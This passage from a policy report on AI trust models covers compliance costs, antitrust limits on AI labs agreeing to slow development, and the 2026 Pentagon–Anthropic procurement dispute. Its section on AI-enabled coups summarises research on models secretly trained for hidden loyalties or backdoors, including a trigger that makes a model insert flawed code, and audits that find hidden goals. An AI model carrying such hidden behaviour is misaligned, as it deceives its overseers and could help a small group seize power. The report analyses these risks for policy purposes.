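So almost anyone who sells AI can afford a basic audit, but not a full safety programme. People often reply that a company able to train a frontier model can afford the programme too, since $30 million adds only 3% to a training cost of $1 billion. But Ferguson also said the cost of building a competitive model appears to be falling. If it fell to $100 million, the same programme would add 30%, so fixed compliance costs would matter more just as the market became easier to enter.

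Lawmakers can spare small companies by setting a revenue threshold, but this can discourage companies from growing past it. California and Illinois apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Just below that threshold, a company with a 20% profit margin makes about $100 million a year. If the added duties cost $30 million a year, crossing the threshold cuts its profit to $70 million, and it needs $650 million in revenue to make $100 million again. The company might turn customers away to stay below the threshold, or sell itself to a larger rival.

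Companies do behave like this. Many French labour rules start at 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that unusually many French firms stayed just below that size. To weaken this incentive, the state could refund part of the cost so that a developer never paid more than 10 cents for each dollar of revenue above the threshold. A company earning $510 million would pay $1 million, and only those earning at least $800 million would pay the full $30 million. Growth would then always add more to a company's revenue than to this cost, though somebody would have to fund the refunds.

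Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales could train an extremely capable model and escape California's heaviest duties. A threshold based on computing power would cover that start-up, but developers could keep their training just below the limit. The short capability test described earlier for licensing would be a better guide, though it would have to be cheap.

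### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable from 25 May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. It gave websites a reason to use fewer vendors, the outside companies that place their ads, count their visitors or host their videos, because many vendors collect personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied which vendors the websites kept.

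The study covered more than 27,000 websites, the most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Its software opened each home page 14 times between 23 May and December 2018, through a connection that made it look like a visitor from France, and recorded which vendors' servers the page contacted. A week after the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

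Concentration rose by 17% because websites tended to drop small vendors. If every vendor had lost 15% of its websites, market shares and the index would have stayed the same. Of the websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's.

| Type of vendor | HHI before | HHI after one week | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
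|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17% | +1% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25% | +6% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2% | −2% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +6% | 0% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +4% | −4% |

By the end of 2018 the overall increase had almost disappeared, but advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, kept about a quarter of its increase. The short-run result is fairly convincing because three quarters of the fall in vendor use came within days of the deadline. The long-run result is weaker because Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group, since the law also affected how websites outside Europe treated European visitors. The number of vendors per site had been growing before the law, so without it the December figures would probably have been higher.

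Weak enforcement may also explain the recovery. European regulators did not fine anybody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have brought vendors back when they saw that nobody was being fined. Strict enforcement might have made the concentration last.

Market shares also leave out companies that never start. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of existing apps and halved the number of new ones. Some of the apps that left may have been abusing people's data, and driving those out would count as a success.

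Websites use many vendors at once and can drop one by deleting a few lines of code, which is easier than replacing an AI model. But a hospital or bank choosing a model also worries about its own legal risk, and a well-known supplier looks safer. Exempting small developers from the rules would not remove their disadvantage, and might make it worse if customers wanted suppliers that complied.

### When a certificate helps a newcomer

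A small developer needs a way to show that its model is safe, even if the law doesn't require one. Suppose 50 potential customers would each have to spend $100,000 to check an unknown company's model. The checks would cost $5 million in total, and many of the customers would buy from a well-known company instead. If all 50 accepted the same $600,000 audit, the unknown company could pay for it and compete for their business.

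Some evidence from online shopping supports this. Daniel Elfenbein, Raymond Fisman and Brian McManus compared nearly identical listings on eBay's British site in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (2015). A badge for reliable sellers raised demand, most of all for sellers with a short track record. The badge also helped more when few competitors had it, so part of the benefit would disappear if every AI developer were certified.

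eBay gave out the badge on the basis of sales it could already observe. An AI audit costs the developer money and needs experts, and only a few hundred people test frontier models full time. A large developer can book them a year ahead, while a start-up may finish its model and find nobody free. California could reduce this problem when it approves verifiers under SB 813, for example by asking them to keep some capacity for small clients. A shortage of auditors would otherwise delay newcomers almost as a slow licence does.

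### Who writes the test

A certificate doesn't help a newcomer that could never meet the standard. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the opinion blog AI Central, raises this objection to the White House accord. It argues that the six signatories already had the four layers of control they promised, so if the accord becomes law, they will have written rules they already meet. Smaller competitors and open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights, would, it argues, have to build all four layers from scratch.

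The argument exaggerates how ready the signatories were. In December the administration gave them until the end of the year to form an internal team and hire an auditor, which would have been unnecessary if they all already had both. The worry about later rules is more convincing. On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on how it expects companies to handle AI. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the guidance cites the accord on the need for rigorous internal controls. Prosecutors may therefore judge companies partly against a document that only six of the largest signed.

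An even smaller group could write the next standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been working on an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules. Cohere competes with all three, so he also has a commercial interest.

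Established companies have skewed safety standards in their own favour before. In 1980 a private American association of fire-safety specialists was due to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that competition law could apply to this conduct, even though many local governments routinely turned the code into law.

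Large developers have to take part in writing standards because they know most about the systems. A standards body can limit their influence by giving customers, small developers and outside researchers enough votes to block a proposal. It can also write standards about results. If a standard requires a model to refuse to help with a particular attack, instead of requiring the company to have a security team of 50, a small company is free to find a cheap way to meet it.

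### Waiting for permission

A licensing review may harm a small company more than a large one, even if both wait the same number of days. An established developer continues to sell its previous model during the review. A start-up with $20 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month has enough money for four months, and a 60-day review takes up half of that time.

Medical device approval shows how this can happen. Ariel Dora Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first company to seek US approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the companies that followed. Small firms were less likely to go first, as one would expect if delay hurts them more. The wait had little to do with how new the technology was, but it shortened once the regulator published objective guidelines.

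Newcomers have to guess what the American review framework requires, which is a commercial argument for publishing it. A company may gain by reporting faults in a rival's model. Amazon's report on Fable 5 may not have had that motive, and a true report is useful whatever its motive, but officials should check such claims before acting on them.

Early access can give the developer's partners an advantage that lasts longer than the head start. Suppose one security company gets a restricted model two months before its competitors. During a trial, it finds 30 flaws in a hospital's network, and a competitor without the model finds 10. If the hospital signs a three-year contract with the first company, that company keeps the customer long after its competitors get the model.

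Small organisations, such as rural hospitals, often benefit from a restricted model only through services sold by companies with early access. A developer could forbid its partners to sell such services, but this would protect the partners' competitors and harm the small organisations. It would be better to admit several competing security companies at the same time. This slightly raises the risk of a leak, but it prevents any single company from controlling who gets the protection.

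### Models that nobody can recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough computers can run the model and sell access to it. Those companies compete on price, and a customer can change supplier without changing model. A start-up can build a product on the model without permission from a developer that might later become a rival. Open-weight models are therefore among the strongest checks on the market power of developers of closed models. They are also the hardest to regulate through licences, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

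A licensing rule can exclude open-weight developers without mentioning them. For example, a licence might require every developer to watch for abusive users and cut them off. Developers that keep a model on their own servers can do this, but open-weight developers cannot, because they do not know who is running the model. Closed developers would gain from such a rule, but it could still be justified, because being unable to cut off an attacker is a real danger.

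A fair test would measure what the new release adds to what attackers already have. If a free model already finds 80 of 100 hidden flaws and the new one finds 82, blocking it would prevent little harm and remove a competitor. If the best free model finds only 20, the case for blocking the new one is much stronger. The comparison has to include foreign models, because an American licence does not stop anybody from downloading a Chinese model.

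Small steps add up. Ten releases that each find seven more flaws than the last would take publicly available models from finding 20 flaws to finding 90, even though each release could pass as a minor improvement. To prevent this, an authority could also set a fixed upper limit, but it would then have to accept that a foreign developer might exceed the limit first.

The other trust models fit open weights better in some ways. An auditor can try to strip out a model's safeguards before publication, as an attacker would afterwards. A developer can also offer the model through its own servers for three months and publish the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. That gives defenders time to repair software, and it delays competition from the open model by three months instead of preventing it.

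### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law treats an agreement between rivals much more harshly than the same decision made by each company alone. This became a practical problem on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that the US government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

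Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. To win, they would have to show that the companies made an agreement, and publicly praising a rival's essay is not necessarily an agreement.

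Slowing down alone may be too expensive for a lab. Suppose two labs each gain $8 billion if both slow down, but only $5 billion if both race, because of accidents and wasted training. If only one races, it gains $10 billion and the other gains $2 billion. Each lab therefore earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. An agreement to slow down solves this problem, leaving each lab with $8 billion instead of $5 billion.

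Price-fixing works the same way. Two shops would each gain by undercutting the other, but both prefer high prices, so they agree to keep them high. One cannot tell from the incentives alone whether a slowdown protects the public or the companies' profits, and it might well do both.

The main relevant US law is the Sherman Act of 1890. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a joint slowdown could be described as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A federal law on joint research offers only partial protection. Good intentions may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

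Much safety cooperation carries little antitrust risk. US authorities said in 2014 that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signature of an attack. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same approach could cover model weaknesses, incident reports and defensive techniques, but that discussions of release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation carry more risk. So OpenAI could probably warn Google about a jailbreak, but an agreement between them to delay their next models until March would be much riskier.

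Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". His suspicion makes economic sense, because an agreement among four labs to slow down is more likely to last if regulation keeps out a fifth that could overtake them. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

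Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, said in September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern and said none had asked. However, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The companies may have gone to other officials, or to Woodward's office after he spoke.

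OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the company need not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start giving the public confidence in its safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed in November to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition.

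Guidance would give companies limited protection, because it indicates only when the government itself is likely to sue. Courts may find it persuasive, but customers and state governments can still bring cases. Under federal law, customers who win can collect three times their losses.

Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, argues that companies may be able to discuss common safety standards under European law if they do not make it harder for others to enter the market or grow. The EU's competition chief has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). That is plausible when customers can leave an unsafe supplier, but less so when competition leads companies to cut their testing short, the problem Amodei described.

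A public rule avoids much of this conflict. If Congress required every developer to wait 60 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one, the labs would not need to agree on anything among themselves. They could lobby for the rule together, since American courts generally protect joint appeals to the government. Congress could apply the wait only to models more capable than any already on sale. Companies that were catching up could then continue at full speed, which would help competition but also put more companies within reach of the most dangerous capabilities.

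## How does each trust model affect political power?

Trust models that leave decisions to companies let unelected executives decide how much risk the public bears. Giving those decisions to a government reduces that danger but lets officials use their control over AI against opponents. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 involved both dangers.

Under self-certification, a company executive can decide that a model is safe enough to sell. Voters who disagree cannot remove the executive, though customers can leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a country. Under licensing or state control of access, citizens can vote the government out, but an official can delay the model of a company that criticised the president or give a friendly organisation early access.

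| Trust model | Executives deciding for the public | Officials acting against opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | High, because the developer decides how much risk others bear | Low, though officials can still use contracts and export rules |
| Third-party audit | Somewhat lower, because a bad decision is harder to hide | Low, unless officials use accreditation to put pressure on auditors |
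| Licence | Lower, because a public authority can refuse | Higher, though published criteria and courts can limit it |
| Access control by the developer | High, because executives choose who gets powerful tools | Low, unless officials influence the choice |
| Access control by the state | Low | Highest, because officials can favour or exclude one organisation at a time |

An independent audit can reduce both dangers a little. It exposes a company that hides a risk, and it makes it harder for officials to invent one as a pretext. But an auditor cannot stop the company or the officials from acting.

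### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the terms. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used the models or switch them off, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

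In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, decides which lawful operations the military carries out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander could reasonably object to having to make that call in the middle of an attack.

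On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

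Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the announcement would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

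Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, using two procurement laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's measures, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

### Why two courts reached different results

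Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, because the two procurement laws send challenges to different courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her. She wrote that they appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic, according to *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (Tillman, 2026).

The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. It accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. But it thought financial harm to one company mattered less than the risk of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of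 War*.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises the court's reasoning.

| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did the Pentagon use? | Section 3252, which covers national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
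| Who can be a risk? | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did officials act? | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because of the contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic have a right to a hearing first? | Yes | No, a hearing afterwards was enough |

The two laws explain much of the difference. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and the appeals court accepted that she could reasonably conclude Anthropic had no hostile motive. But the appeals court held that a supplier "manipulates" a model by training it not to do certain tasks, whatever the supplier's reasons.

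The courts disagreed more directly about why the government acted. Lin pointed to the insults in the announcements and to Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the risks. The appeals court noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits.

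Both motives could have played a part. The Pentagon might well have stopped buying Claude over the contract alone, and Lin agreed that it could choose its own suppliers. But a contract dispute does not explain why a boot manufacturer should stop using Claude. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change supplier, but a weak reason for a boycott by companies whose work has nothing to do with the military's AI.

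The Washington ruling gives officials broad power. National Law Review's analysis warns that it could cover a software company that can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. If such ordinary features make almost every software supplier a possible risk, officials can choose which ones to punish. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, feared that the government could use the law against any contractor that enforced restrictions officials disliked.

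*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not granted a rehearing by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling rejects the wider boycott.

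### Pressure without an order

Officials can often get what they want without issuing an order. They make a request that has no legal force, and the company considers what else they could do to it, such as cancel a contract, open an investigation or restrict exports. If the company complies, there may be no order for a court to review.

Publicly punishing one company can change what others do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials ask a developer to drop a feature worth $50 million. The developer thinks refusal carries a 1% chance of an order that would cost it $2 billion. The expected loss is $20 million, so the developer keeps the feature. Then officials publicly punish another company, and the developer raises its estimate to 10%. The expected loss is now $200 million, so the developer drops the feature.

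The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) makes a similar point about the voluntary review of new models, citing the Pentagon dispute and the June export order.

Unclear rules can extend this pressure to other companies. National Law Review reports that defence contractors have received differently worded requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. The restriction covers only work on the contract, but it is unclear whether that includes company-wide systems such as payroll. Some contractors may remove Claude entirely to be safe, which would partly recreate the boycott that Lin rejected.

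The law does forbid some informal pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. But in 2025 an appeals court ruled that the regulator was immune from paying damages.

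It is often harder to prove that the pressure caused the company's decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social-media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused their injuries. A customer challenging the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 would face a similar problem, since OpenAI might have delayed the model for its own reasons.

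The company under pressure has better evidence, but it also has to keep dealing with the government. Mondaq notes that Anthropic chose to work with officials over the June export controls instead of challenging them in court. Anthropic's case against the Pentagon was unusually easy to document because Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions and their anger on social media. If they had made the same threats by telephone, Lin would have had much less evidence of their motives.

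### Could officials trade approval for political favours?

A government that controls releases could approve a model on condition that it gives flattering answers about the president. It could also give its supporters a powerful model before an election. The Center for American Progress imagines officials making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee, or blocking one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family has invested. It also imagines officials issuing secret orders about a model's content. These examples are hypothetical, and no public evidence shows that US officials have made such a deal over the release of a frontier model.

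China openly makes political content a condition of approval by requiring public AI services to pass a test that covers it. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to the public, but a developer may change its public model too if that is cheaper than maintaining two.

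American officials have also obtained political or financial concessions from companies in other industries. In July 2025 the Federal Communications Commission approved the takeover of Paramount, which owns the broadcaster CBS, after the buyer promised a range of viewpoints and an ombudsman to handle complaints of bias. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. These cases make a similar deal over AI more plausible, but they do not show that one has happened.

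Researchers could look for political conditions by asking a model the same political questions before and after a government review. Fable 5 would allow a rough test, because the public used it before and after the shutdown. A clear shift towards the administration's views would be suspicious, though Anthropic might have changed the model for another reason. The test would not detect a deal made before the first release.

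Favoured access is harder to detect because the lists of early users are partly secret. The Brennan Center points out that some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. These donations don't show that any developer bought an approval. But when a government publishes neither its criteria nor its decisions, an honest official will find it very difficult to show that a donation had no effect.

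### Could control of AI lead to a coup?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that future AI, more capable than people at most tasks, could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy.

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some soldiers carried out orders slowly, and within hours members of parliament got into the parliament building and voted to end it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this protection.

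A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. Some of the soldiers sent to the parliament in Seoul during the December 2024 martial law declaration hesitated to carry out their orders, and robots in their place might not have.

The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to her. The models would pass their safety tests and be deployed across the government and armed forces, then help her take control. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, shows that a simple version of such hidden behaviour is possible. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

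A small group could also gain sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. The group could use this advantage to gather power until nobody could stop it.

"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that developers make their models refuse to help with a coup, check them for secret loyalties and share their most powerful capabilities with several institutions. It also recommends that governments set rules for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy critical systems from several suppliers.

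Self-certification is weak against secret loyalties, because the person who planted one may also control the tests. Outside auditors could find them if they had enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, without that access, failed. A licence would help against a rogue executive but much less against a president who controlled the licensing authority. State control of access could make sole access more likely, especially if one official chose all the users.

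The Pentagon dispute involved early versions of some of these problems. Michael's worry that Anthropic might secretly alter its models resembles the fear of secret loyalties. Lin found no evidence for Michael's worry, and the Pentagon tests each model before using it. Anthropic's refusal to support lethal autonomous warfare would keep one supplier's models out of the kind of force a president could misuse. The Pentagon reduced its choice of suppliers by excluding Anthropic.

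One objection to the coup argument is that it assumes abilities AI does not have and a level of trust armies may never give it. Replacing most soldiers with AI would take years, so a parliament would have time to notice. That delay offers less protection against hacking or persuasion, which a small group could use without buying weapons.

Other powerful organisations will also have advanced AI. If a company's rivals are three months behind, they might use their own systems to expose or resist its plans. This protection would weaken if AI made AI research so fast that a three-month lead became decisive, and nobody knows whether that will happen.

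The safeguards also have drawbacks. Sharing a powerful model with more institutions makes it harder for one group to dominate but raises the risk of theft. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders may wrongly refuse a lawful one during a war. Whoever trains it also gains some influence over the military. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law, training a model to refuse to help with a coup might count as "manipulating" it, so a hostile Pentagon could treat the safeguard as a supply-chain risk.

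Nobody can estimate the chance of such a coup with much confidence. Coups are very rare in rich democracies, but that record comes from a time when plotters needed human help. The argument is strong enough to justify buying AI systems from several suppliers and checking them for secret loyalties, since both also help against ordinary failures and spies. It gives much less support to expensive measures that would help only against a coup.

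### The democratic case for state control

An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how much danger the public should accept. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law or cut off funding, and courts can overturn an illegal order. A chief executive answers mainly to a board and investors, and most people the company's product could harm have no vote in the company.

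Hegseth made a version of this argument when he said that the American people and their president, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces. If surveillance law is out of date, as Anthropic argued, Congress is responsible for changing it. A supplier can write its own limits into a contract, good or bad, with equally little public consent.

The argument would be stronger if there were only one supplier, because its contract terms would then work almost like law. But according to Hegseth, many other vendors were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's refusal therefore denied the government one product but left it free to carry out the same operations with another.

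Security threats strengthen the case for state control. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign government is about to steal or misuse a model. Holding a public hearing before acting could take weeks and warn the attacker. Officials can also weigh threats to the whole country, while a company mainly sees its own products and customers.

This case depends on the state being accountable. Voters can punish a bad decision only if they learn about it, so officials have to disclose the decision, even if they keep the technical evidence secret. Courts can correct an illegal order only if the company receives reasons and a judge can see the evidence, including classified evidence. Officials also have to disclose whatever they keep from the public to somebody outside the administration. American law already requires presidents to tell congressional leaders about covert operations.

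Congress built a similar check into Section 3252, which requires the defense secretary to notify its committees and to find that no milder measure is reasonably available. Hegseth notified the committees by letter, but Lin noted that the letters did not describe the milder measures he had considered. Members of Congress therefore knew about the designation but could not judge whether it was necessary.

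Urgency justifies only a short restriction. An agency that discovers an imminent attack may have to act within hours, but it can explain itself to a judge within days. The Pentagon and Anthropic exchanged emails about the contract for three months before the designation, so it is difficult to see why the company could not have had a hearing first. The D.C. Circuit still accepted that the government needed to act quickly.

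The state also needs competent people who are independent enough to give unwelcome advice. In June the Brennan Center reported that the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had lost a third of its staff, and that a political purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025 could weaken its work reviewing new models. An agency with too few experts will find it harder to tell whether a company is exaggerating or hiding a danger, and officials who fear dismissal may say they have found whatever danger their superiors want them to find.

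The official who negotiates with a company should not also judge whether it is a threat. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence before a designation under Section 3252. According to Lin, the government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who had spent the previous three months negotiating with Anthropic.

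## Do the people affected accept these decisions?

Most Americans want tighter control of AI, but most also doubt that their government can provide it. Few surveys have asked about the particular decisions of 2026, so we know less about how far Americans accept them. When the polling company Verasight asked about Anthropic's Fable 5 during the shutdown, more than half of respondents said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. The export order targeted foreign users, who had no vote in the country that issued it.

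### Wanting rules without trusting the regulator

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling group, but majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more.

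Confidence in the regulator is much lower. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February how much confidence they had in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". 5% had a great deal or quite a bit, 20% had some, and 67% had little or none. A slightly smaller share, 59%, had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

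Pew did this survey before the June executive order and the Fable 5 shutdown, but later polls don't suggest that those events increased public support. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Distrust of the government also depends on who runs it. Pew Research Center asked the same questions in August 2024, under President Biden, and its report *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares the two years. The figures count people who lean towards a party as members.

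| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Democrats' distrust of the government rose by 20 points, but their distrust of companies rose by only 6. The change of president is the obvious explanation, but it can't explain all of the distrust, because most people in each party distrusted the government as an AI regulator even when their own party held the presidency. An agency that reviews models for the president would probably lose much of one party's trust, and gain some of the other's, whenever the presidency passed from one party to the other.

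### Who should write the rules, and who should test?

More people trust independent experts to regulate AI than trust the government or AI companies. Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to do it. Experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency (33%), AI companies (21%) and an international organisation (21%), while 17% trusted nobody on the list.

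People also want different bodies to write the rules and to test AI systems. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes an earlier Gallup survey in which 54% of US adults wanted the government to write the rules and 53% wanted companies to agree on shared ones; respondents could choose both. When Gallup asked who should test systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% chose the government and 37% chose individual companies.

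People who choose "independent experts" probably don't picture an auditor that the developer chooses and pays, so their answers may support third-party audits less strongly than they appear to. Nobody seems to have asked whether they would still trust an auditor hired this way.

Support for international oversight depends heavily on how it is described. Navigator gave a body run by the United Nations as its example of an international organisation, and many Americans dislike the UN. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, international *scientific* organisations came first and AI companies fourth.

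In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report asking 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. Among those who chose a type of organisation, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership, but the most common single answer was "none of the above". The question was also about running powerful systems, which is a different job from checking that someone else runs them safely.

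### From 25% to 81%

Support for government control of AI varies widely with the question asked. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, during the Fable 5 shutdown, support ranged from 30% to 81%. The table adds results from Gallup, Pew and Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), a May poll of 1,002 registered voters.

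| Survey | Question, in brief | Share favouring or trusting the government |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | Should it have authority to block a system "found to pose a risk"? | 81% |
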